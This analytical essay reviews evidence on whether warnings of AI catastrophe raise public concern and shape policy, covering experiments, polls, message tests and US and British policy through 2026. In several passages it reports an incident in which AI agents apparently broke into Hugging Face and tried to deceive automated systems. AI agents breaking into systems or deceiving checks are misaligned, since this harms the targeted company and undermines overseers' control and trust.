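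Concern seems easy to raise. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI, and every story made its readers more concerned.

There is much less evidence about priority. The Observatory asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction, and after the article or video, an average of 40% ranked AI higher than before or added it to the list. Many would naturally think of AI after spending the last few minutes on AI and extinction. The question also compares AI only with other causes of extinction, so someone could move AI from third place to first and still care more about rent. The Harvard question doesn't make people choose between priorities either, since they can agree that AI belongs "alongside" pandemics without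 making any other issue a lower priority.

Frightening people may also do little to make them act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization.

### Telling researchers what they want to hear

Experiments that warn people of catastrophe can produce demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the researcher wants. Suppose a woman says there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, reads an article by someone who thinks it will, and is then asked the question again. She can guess what the researcher is hoping for, and she might answer 20% to be helpful.

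Participants may give the answer they think researchers want, especially in studies that question the same people before and after they read a text. The risk is also high in studies that ask people whether a text has changed them, because the question practically suggests the answer. *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot in which participants spent an average of three minutes on material about AI catastrophe, after which 79% said that their concern had increased. Some of them had presumably become more concerned, but others may have said so out of politeness.

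An unpublished experiment with 1,200 Americans questioned separate groups once each, so no one had an earlier answer to adjust. In the control group, 2% gave existential risk from AI the highest of seven ratings, compared with 9% of those who read an article written to frighten them. The readers could still have guessed the article's purpose and answered accordingly.

The same is true of the people who saw Hoes and Gilardi's catastrophe headlines, and it could explain some of the rise in their ratings of existential risk. It is less of a problem for the test of distraction, because someone eager to please would rate catastrophe higher but would have no obvious reason to change her answers about bias or job losses.

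A better safeguard is to give the comparison group a different message with the same apparent purpose. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *The As-If Machine*, in two experiments unrelated to the dangers of AI. Each participant worked with an AI system to write a story about the participant's own life after a policy failure. In one experiment, cuts to medical training had delayed a specialist appointment by 14 months, and in the other, a cyberattack had knocked out satellites.

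One comparison group read an expert-written story on the same subject, and another used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The story's readers could guess as easily as the main participants that the researchers wanted support for science funding or satellite security. If people were only trying to please the researchers, the readers and the main participants should have given similar answers.

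Support for satellite security was 0.54 standard deviations higher among people who had written about the attack than among those who had read about one. The difference was 0.67 when the comparison group had written about an unrelated subject. Most of the effect therefore remains in the stricter comparison with readers, which suggests that participants guessing the study's purpose explains only a small part of it. That comparison can't fully rule out guessing, because writing about their own ruined commute might make the purpose more obvious to participants than reading a report does.

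The corresponding differences in support for science funding were just 0.16 and 0.10, and the second could be zero. Yet the writing made people in both experiments feel the problem was closer to their own lives, by nearly the same amount. A warning about AI could similarly make a catastrophe feel close but hardly change what people want the government to do.

Experiments on AI risk could copy the design by giving the comparison group a dull official report that reaches the same conclusion as the frightening article. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* partly controls for these effects. Its experts read a randomly assigned text, and the baseline text was a WIRED article about preventing AI misuse that never mentioned extinction. This controls for the effect of reading about AI, but not for experts guessing that the researchers want more concern about extinction.

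### How long the fear lasts

All the measurements of fear described here come from the same session or evening as the warning. The Observatory did not investigate how long its effects lasted, but it says that, according to previous research, about half of such effects tend to persist. If so, the figure that rose from 13.5% to 20.3% would fall back to about 17%.

Half the effect remained after one month, but that doesn't show how long it would last. A single article could have permanently shifted someone's view of the future by the remaining 3.4 points, or the effect could keep halving every month, leaving about a tenth of a point after six months. Both patterns give the same result at one month, so a researcher would need at least two follow-ups to tell them apart.

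No experiment that warned people of an AI catastrophe seems to have included a follow-up weeks later to check whether the effect had faded. Fading would matter less if repeated warnings renewed the effect, but they might bore people instead, and an experiment that warns people only once cannot show which would happen.

A follow-up would need a control group even more than the original survey did. Someone who heard Soares in March 2026 and answered the questions again in September could have read about the Hugging Face break-in in the meantime, as could people who hadn't heard him.

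## Polls and message tests on concern and demand for policy

Polls measure people's everyday opinions about AI, whereas experiments with warnings measure how far those opinions can move in a few minutes. The poll results look contradictory because most people say that AI worries them, yet AI ranks near the bottom when they judge which problems are biggest.

### Why worried people rank AI low

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to mobilise the public on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). A year later, Futurion, a Swedish think tank founded by white-collar trade unions, ran a similar survey and published it as *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt. Under ytan* ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse").

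Respondents to the Swedish survey rated how big a problem each of 19 issues is today. War and terrorism came first, crime second, mental health third and AI 15th. They were also asked how worried they were about 18 uses and risks of AI, and a majority were extremely or moderately worried about 16 of them. 72% were this worried about scam bots, 69% about automated decisions in war and 57% about mass unemployment. The list also included AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones.

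These answers are consistent, because most of the AI risks on the second list also fall under another problem on the first. Scam bots fall under crime, for example, and automated weapons under war. A Swede who fears losing her job to AI can call unemployment, which ranked sixth, a very big problem. When Futurion asked how AI would change each problem over five years, respondents were most pessimistic about misinformation and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, interpret the five-country survey similarly. They think most people see AI as one of the social and economic pressures that make life less stable.

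The word "today" probably matters too, since people would plausibly rank AI higher when a question is about the future. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years. Just over a third included AI development, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security. The countries and the list of problems were also different, so the longer period may not fully explain AI's higher rank.

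Many people also expect AI to harm others rather than themselves. Only 29% of Swedish workers thought AI would do much to automate their own job, and nearly half expected little or no effect.

Others are both hopeful and worried. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equally common across 32 countries, and that the same people increasingly feel both. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and is nervous about where AI is leading may not think of it as a "problem" the way crime is.

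Questions about specific risks may also exaggerate how much people worry from day to day. People who have never thought about AI-designed viruses will probably say they are worried once a pollster mentions them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025 on how much they worried about AI's possible effects, and most answered "only a little bit" or "not at all".

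### Trends since 2023

That survey did find that worry had risen since 2023. But few pollsters have asked the same question about AI for long enough to show a trend, and those who have don't all find the same one.

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts. In 2026, 52% chose equal amounts and only 9% chose more good than harm. Opinion has changed most among adults under 30. The share of them who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

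Young people look like the least worried group in a June 2026 poll published in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Asked whether they were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 chose concern, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The difference from Gallup's result may come from the wording of the questions. Gallup's question is about what AI does now, and younger people may be more likely to have met its effects at school or when looking for a first job. The June poll's question is about risks, which people can fear without having seen any harm yet.

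Ipsos, by contrast, says that attitudes in the 32 countries it surveys have hardly shifted since a sudden change between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived. An average over so many countries could easily hide a change among young Americans.

The main repeated measure of public opinion on extinction from AI is of awareness. This is different from belief, since someone can know the argument that AI may cause extinction and think it is nonsense. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, by Existential Risk Observatory, reports that awareness is rising faster than in the previous two years. The Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness, suggests that faster progress in AI and the incidents of summer 2026 may be responsible, but it has few data points.

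A better test of whether those incidents changed opinion may soon be possible. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys with the same core questions, one in February and March and one that ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own models. Both surveys used a panel recruited by random sampling, which makes them more reliable than polls of people who sign up online. Asking the same questions again would let the center compare opinion before and after most people could have heard about OpenAI's role.

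### Did concern about losing control fall by half?

Two accounts of public opinion on losing control of AI contradict each other, although both cite Seismic. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that concern was holding steady at around 60% in various polls. A 2026 forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, says Seismic found that concern had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years.

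Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the British government's technology department and a 2025 survey by Seismic for their figure, but don't give the wording of either question. Two organisations that ask different people different questions can both get about 60% even if opinion changed a lot between the surveys.

The post has the same problem. Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, so a figure from two years earlier would have to come from another survey, probably someone else's. The post doesn't give the questions either.

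Part of the gap may arise because pollsters differ in which answers they count as concern. Futurion, for example, combines people who are "extremely" and "moderately" worried. In a hypothetical poll where 12% of respondents are extremely worried about losing control of AI, 24% moderately, 25% slightly and 39% not at all, Futurion's method would give 36%, while counting everyone with any worry would give 61%.

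The wording of the danger also matters. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84% of voters agreed with a statement that losing control of increasingly powerful AI is a serious risk and that Congress should make sure something is done about it. That statement combines two claims, and people often agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Someone who answered "moderately worried" to one question and "agree" to another would be expressing the same opinion, but pollsters might count the two answers differently.

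So neither account is good evidence of a trend. To find one, a pollster would have to ask similar samples the same question, with the same answer options, in different years. Oddly, both accounts support the same advice, to stop leading with extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that years of warnings have failed to raise concern, and the post argues that concern fell despite them. Even if concern did fall, that would not show that the warnings caused the fall or that concern would have been just as low without them.

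### What voters choose depends on the alternative

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation of advanced AI, polled 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It describes its research as independent, and it published the full wording of its questions. Most of the policy questions made people choose between two options.

| Options | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
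| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required government review of the most capable models, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

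Support for a ban on AI more powerful than today's was 63% or 21% of voters, depending on the alternative offered. A voter could consistently give both answers. Someone who ranks safety standards first, a ban second and no regulation last would choose a ban over no regulation but safety standards over a ban. But campaigners for and against a ban could each truthfully claim that voters sided with them by more than three to one.

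The wording of each option matters too. The mandatory standards included guardrails to stop AI from helping anyone make bioweapons or from evading human control, while the no-regulation option left users responsible for anything illegal. The institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection. But in the same report it says that sceptics of regulation worry about slower drug discovery and losing ground to China, which sound like stronger objections to regulation.

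The institute usefully tried several wordings. Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%, always well ahead of the alternative. This is good evidence that most voters lean towards oversight, but not of exactly how many do. The stated margin of error, 4.2 percentage points, covers only chance differences between samples, not the effect of wording or any difference between voters in general and people who sign up for online surveys.

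The highest support, 86%, was for a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. The question left out how the switch would work, who would control it and what it would cost. Almost anyone could support the idea, including someone who thinks an AI takeover is absurd but wants to be able to stop a machine that breaks down.

Support for a policy is a poor guide to fear of catastrophe. JUST Capital, a nonprofit that surveys Americans about business, asked supporters of a pause in AI development which concern they would most want it to address. AI safety, which included losing control and AI causing harm, was the choice of 20%, compared with 21% for data privacy and security and 16% for accuracy.

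None of these answers shows how high a priority voters give to the policies they support. Someone might support an off switch and a pause but vote entirely on food prices. In the institute's poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but they were predicting politics in general, not their own votes.

### Choosing the best and worst of four messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI and asked which would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

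The researchers tested 18 messages using best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and the least compelling. Each person saw each message 3.3 times on average, and each message appeared about 3,500 times in the whole study.

Researchers can score such data in several ways. The simplest is this:

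score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

Scores range from −1, for a message always picked as worst, to 1, for a message always picked as best. This method separates good messages from fair ones better than asking people to rate each message from 1 to 5, because people often give high ratings to everything.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also had the most similar results, which suggests that exact wording mattered less for them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last.

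Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme. The other two averaged about zero. A different sentence about extinction might also have done better or worse than the ones tested.

In the paper's detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last for most groups, and fourth out of six themes for people aged 18 to 24. The abstract nevertheless describes it as the worst theme "across all demographics".

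### A low rank can hide an effect

In every question of a best-worst test, respondents pick one message as best and one as worst, however good or bad the messages are. The scores therefore always average zero, and they do not show how people would have responded if they had seen no message.

In a made-up example, 5% of people would sign a petition without reading any message, 12% after reading one about jobs, 10% after one about weapons, 9% after one about inequality and 8% after one about extinction. People who judged these effects perfectly would always pick jobs as best and extinction as worst. The extinction message would then score −1, the lowest possible score, even though it raised signatures by more than half. Even if none of the messages made anyone more likely to sign, one would still come first.

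Respondents also compared messages on existential risk with strong alternatives. If messages were selected fully at random, about three-quarters of the questions that included a message on existential risk also included at least one about jobs or children.

The test's ranking is useful to a campaigner choosing a single sentence for a leaflet. Judging whether a talk on extinction is worth giving at all requires a comparison with people who heard no message. In the controlled experiments described earlier, catastrophic messages raised perceived risk, but those experiments measured beliefs, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked about action.

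They also asked people to predict their own behaviour, which people are often bad at. In their focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of losing one as a political matter. Many saw retraining as their own responsibility. The winning theme may therefore produce fewer petitions than its score suggests.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a study that came closer to measuring action. In a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab had people read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction came last in two countries and with two methods, which makes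 its low rank more believable. The middling score for jobs suggests that the top of the ranking is less stable. The index seems to be relative, since the highest score was exactly 100, so a score of 14 may still mean that reading about extinction made some people more willing to act.

### Does fear of death explain the low rank?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail. The first, drawn from terror management theory, is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to the theory, reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world and dismiss whatever reminded them. People also underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

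Avoidance of death doesn't seem to be the main cause, because it should also hurt messages about other deadly things. Yet messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could also kill the reader, did better than those about inequality, which don't threaten anyone's life. The researchers suggest that worries about global security helped the weapons messages. They may be right, in which case familiarity with a danger can outweigh any wish to avoid thinking about it.

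Their other evidence supports the same conclusion. They report that internet searches about AI and suicide rose sharply after news coverage of people who had died, including two teenagers, while searches about AI and extinction stayed low. People in their focus groups repeatedly brought up the teenagers. A defender of the theory could reply that it is about a person's own death, not the death of someone else's child. That is a fair reply about the suicides, but it doesn't work for the weapons.

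The researchers also have to explain *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they list among successes in mobilising the public. They say viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War, so nuclear war was not remote from their experience. This explanation relies on personal experience and would work just as well if people did not tend to avoid thinking about death.

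Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Researchers could test this fairly easily by writing a message about AI escaping human control and, for some readers chosen at random, adding a sentence saying that everyone would die. If people avoid reminders of death, the added sentence should make them less willing to act. If people instead find the danger far-fetched, adding a real example should help more than leaving out the deaths.

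Trippenbach and colleagues at Seismic are themselves worried about catastrophe, so they had no obvious motive to find that warnings about it do badly. But the finding also supports their strategy. They want campaigners to win support by talking about jobs and children, then steer it towards measures such as safety testing before release, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign might produce only age limits on chatbots.

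### Messages about bias and accountability

For *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute tested messages that leave out catastrophe. The institute, a nonprofit that advises advocates on how to talk about social issues, designed the messages with partners who work on AI in the public interest. It published the methods in May 2026, but the fieldwork ended in August 2024, so the participants knew an earlier generation of AI.

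In three surveys, a total of 7,867 American adults either read a short message or went straight to the questions. The messages said that AI amplifies bias in society, that the government is failing in its responsibility, or that companies put profits above the public interest. The institute then measured beliefs about bias, confidence that society can reduce it, and support for policies such as letting people sue companies whose AI causes harm. It warned people that some of the policies might raise taxes, a useful precaution because it makes people a little less likely to agree automatically.

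These tests can show whether talk of bias and accountability increases support for regulation, but not whether it increases support more than talk of extinction does. To measure priority, for instance, the institute had people rank six issues, which included cybersecurity, internet addiction and bias in AI but not AI takeover.

In the first survey, the institute used three pairs of messages in which one version added a deflationary description of AI, saying that it "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". Comparing the two versions would show how that clause affects people's beliefs and their support for regulation, but the institute's planned analysis compared each message only with no message.

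In an earlier pilot, 250 people each read one of five definitions of AI, all of them about finding patterns in data. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding of AI had changed, and two of the definitions made people less inclined to describe it as sentient. One of the two included the clause about consciousness, while the other simply called AI a computer process for identifying patterns. So people may stop picturing AI as conscious without being told what it lacks. However, the pilot had no group that read no definition, and answering the same questions twice may itself have affected people's answers.

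### From present harms to the Hugging Face break-in

A message about extinction that does badly on its own might do better after other messages. The research firm Engagious tested this in focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and reported the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial while listening to a script to show how they feel about each part.

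In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers which had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

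The sequence that worked with all four groups started with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then covered the break-in, followed by future dangers, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe and AI threatening humans by itself. It ended with specific rules, such as tests by the Department of Energy, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch".

The more convincing account of the danger apparently persuaded people. If people mainly avoid reminders of death, it should have made them more defensive, so the result fits better with the idea that the danger had seemed unreal. That idea would also help explain why existential risk ranked low in October 2025, when campaigners had no such incident to point to.

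But this was a small study with no control group, and its report doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for it. Engagious set out to find a persuasive case for safety rules, and it also wrote the opposing script, which it says was full of weak arguments. It changed several other things between rounds. In the August script, it admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which did much better. Any of these changes could have contributed to the effect.

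The persuasive account of the break-in may also have misled people about what happened. Engagious summarises the incident as a model that escaped, hacked others and engaged in deception, but METR found that the agents were mostly trying to deceive automated systems, not people. Listeners who imagined a machine lying to its makers would have been more frightened than the evidence warranted, though they would have been right that AI agents had broken into a real company.

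In both rounds, conservatives were more willing to accept specific rules than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

The July groups also backed all six policies that Engagious proposed, whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. Because support was already high, the more frightening August script could make the danger more believable without increasing support much.

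## What the policy record shows

Laws, executive orders and summit programmes show what governments did and when, so researchers can check whether new rules followed new descriptions of AI. Since 2023, warnings of catastrophe in the United States and Britain have been followed by meetings, statements and voluntary promises more often than by binding requirements. It is harder to tell whether the warnings caused any of these.

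### How a description could reach a government

A senator might support an AI law because her voters fear a takeover and demand a law. She might also act because a scientist or the head of an AI company has warned her in private, even if her voters never mention the subject. Or she might ignore everyone for years, until an AI system breaks into a company and makes the warnings believable.

On most issues, changing voters' views seems to do little to change policy. The most-cited study of whether US policy follows public opinion covered nearly 1,800 policy questions over two decades. It found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect, because policy follows elites and organised interests.

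An issue that decides elections may be different, and AI came close to being one in November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result doesn't separate voters afraid of extinction from voters angry about their electricity bills.

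Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures that restrict data centres. William Lawrence, a new member of Congress from Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. If other candidates copy him, opposition to data centres could help elect members of Congress who support a pause to prevent catastrophe, even if few voters asked for one.

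### The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

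The question soon reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Commission president's address to the European Parliament (Price, *Big bang, low bar*, 2024). In November 2023, the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Of its four roundtables on risks, three covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness.

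The organisers said they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, but thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle them better. This is a reasonable way to plan an international meeting, since a catastrophe would cross borders, while a biased hiring program may affect only one country. But the plan left only one table out of four for the harms that critics wanted to discuss.

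Neither the summit nor the safety commitments that President Biden negotiated with AI companies in July and September 2023 put legal duties on those companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further by requiring developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Luccioni and LaCroix think this threshold made the order out of date almost as soon as it took effect.

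### "Big bang, low bar"

In June 2023, between the statement and the summit, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. It called warnings of existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and suggested that they help technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, replied that the editors had overlooked a basic principle of risk management. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggested the slogan "big bang, low bar".

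Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill illustrates the principle. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a crew of seven comes to 0.007 expected deaths, while a one-in-ten-million chance of losing all eight billion people on Earth comes to 800.

Price bases a figure of about one in ten million on aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. He treats this as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that threatens the species. It is very crude because AI development has no repeating unit like a flight, so the limit depends on the period chosen. One in ten million per year would be much stricter than the same figure per century.

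Price also answers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. He replies that decision-makers have to rely on experts to say which dangers are credible, and that the probabilities some AI researchers give are far from tiny. He argues that *Nature* could not have had enough expertise to be confident that these researchers are wrong, though he doesn't endorse their estimates himself.

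This is a good reply to anyone who thinks extinction should not be discussed at all, but it is less useful to a legislator with limited time, who also needs to know what her work on each problem would achieve. A harm that is certain and that she can fix may deserve her time more than an unlikely one she can do nothing about. Price recommends handling short-term and long-term risks together, partly because early decisions about a technology restrict later ones. His argument does not settle the factual question of whether governments can do this without neglecting present harms.

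### Did present harms lose out?

The distraction experiments tested individual readers, not legislatures or foundations.

An informal analysis from late 2023 looked for signs that concern about existential risk was distracting from AI's existing harms. It examined policy, web searches, social media followers and grants, and found few. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had warned that month that prioritizing hypothetical existential harms would divert money and legislative attention. She then praised the order as comprehensive. Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference.

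Several groups that work on present harms got larger grants than before. The yearly amounts here are each grant's total divided by its length in years.

| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021, per year | Grant in 2023, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.11 million | $0.44 million |
| Ford Foundation to DAIR | $0.33 million | $0.55 million |
| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $0.10 million | $0.18 million |

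MacArthur gave DAIR $1 million in 2021, but the analysis lists no new grant from MacArthur in 2023. In November 2023, however, ten foundations together promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

The analysis also used a statistical model of Google searches. When searches about existential risk from AI rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright were 0.3 standard deviations lower and searches about the Algorithmic Justice League were 0.3 higher. Most of the other estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that no omitted factor affects both kinds of search, which is unlikely. Also, most people who search for "copyright" probably aren't thinking about AI.

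The author, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction, admitted that each piece of evidence was weak. The evidence also covered a very short period. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so they may have decided on some of the 2023 funding before the warnings. Legislators can easily introduce bills, and most bills never become law.

The analysis's biggest weakness is that interest in all AI topics grew after ChatGPT appeared. Ford's support for DAIR rose from $0.33 million to $0.55 million a year, but it might have risen further, for example to $0.80 million, if nobody had mentioned extinction. The analysis can rule out a collapse in support for work on present harms, but not that this support grew more slowly than it otherwise would have.

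Later setbacks for rules on present harms had more obvious causes. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the removal of Biden's AI policies among Trump's achievements. The removal ended both the provisions on bias and the reporting duty for the most powerful models, so neither gained at the other's expense. European Union lawmakers delayed and cut back key parts of the AI Act as part of a drive to simplify regulation. A defender of the distraction hypothesis could reply that talk of doom made all AI regulation look fanciful and easier to cut, but that claim would need evidence from the people who made the cuts.

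Luccioni and LaCroix think that talk of losing control pushes aside questions about energy, water, labour and data ownership. Yet they also list places that have temporarily halted data centre construction, including San Francisco, New York State and Thailand. According to Crowell & Moring, the US Senate voted 73 to 25 in November 2026 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The halts and the vote came while warnings of catastrophe were unusually prominent.

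Data centres may attract policy attention more easily than other AI harms, though, because people can see them and they affect electricity bills. Someone whom a biased program rejects for a job may never learn that it was biased. If talk of extinction draws attention away from any harm, it is more likely to be a hidden one like this, because the people affected may not know to complain. But news coverage offers little evidence that even hidden harms are being displaced, since less than a tenth of the articles on AI harms from 2022 to 2024 mentioned existential risk.

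### A hundred British parliamentarians

ControlAI, a campaign group in Britain, has warned legislators directly about the risk of extinction from AI. A three-person team briefed members of both houses of Parliament and persuaded more than a hundred of them, from different parties, to publicly back AI safety measures.

This happened without a mass movement. PauseAI, another group that campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. In Social Change Lab's trial, human extinction was also the harm that made British adults least willing to act. Politicians may therefore respond well to a message that does badly with the public.

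One likely reason is that a legislator in a private meeting can raise her doubts and hear a reply, as the Harvard audience could. She also needs less motivation than a voter, because adding her name to a statement is an ordinary part of her job. And she takes little risk with the public, since most British people tell pollsters they want stronger regulation of AI.

ControlAI's campaign has had real but limited success. Its supporters in Parliament number more than a hundred, but that is less than a tenth of the two houses combined, and those who agreed to a meeting may already have been worried. Britain still has no law on the most powerful AI systems, and the government's promised AI bill has stalled. Meanwhile, AI companies and their allies have held more than 530 meetings at ministerial level. The campaign has shown that a few people can change what many legislators say, but passing a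 law also requires ministers to find time for it.

### From warnings to an accord in 2026

In June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening sentence, but it also sets up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable models before their release. Crowell & Moring suggest that this was a reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. The order came a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

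On 23 July, two Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed the FRONTIER Act, with support from a Democrat, Lori Trahan. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's main requirements are independent audits, incident reports and assessments of "catastrophic risk", and they vary with the size of the developer.

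The warnings intensified in September. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, were both about how fast companies should develop AI. Amodei asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. On 23 September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that two progressive members of Congress wanted to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

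Six days later, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for companies to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole system. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method.

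The same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

| Date | Measure | Term for the technology or danger | Binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Executive order on advanced AI | "Advanced artificial intelligence" | None on companies; review before release is voluntary |
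| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | "Catastrophic risk" | None unless it becomes law |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar's proposal | "Superintelligence" | None unless it becomes law |
| 29 September | White House Accord | "Super intelligence" | None; companies promise audits and monitoring |
| 29 September | Executive order on terminology | "Super Intelligence" | Federal agencies must change their wording |

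Neither the Accord nor the June order put a binding duty on a company, although from their wording the Accord sounds like the strictest measure in force and the June order like the mildest. The Accord took up something like the first of Amodei's three requests, since its outside auditors resemble the outside evaluators he asked for. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models.

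Binding rules came from the states. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of state laws that require companies to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and, in Illinois, undergo safety audits. These laws use fairly dry language about transparency and incidents, so it seems legislators can impose strict duties without dramatic language.

By December, federal policy had also become stricter. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate policy and write a report within 120 days. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the force gave leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also describe three serious bills in Congress, each of which would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before companies could release advanced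 models. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, companies are already waiting for permission under an officially voluntary system, and comparing official texts underestimates how much policy has changed.

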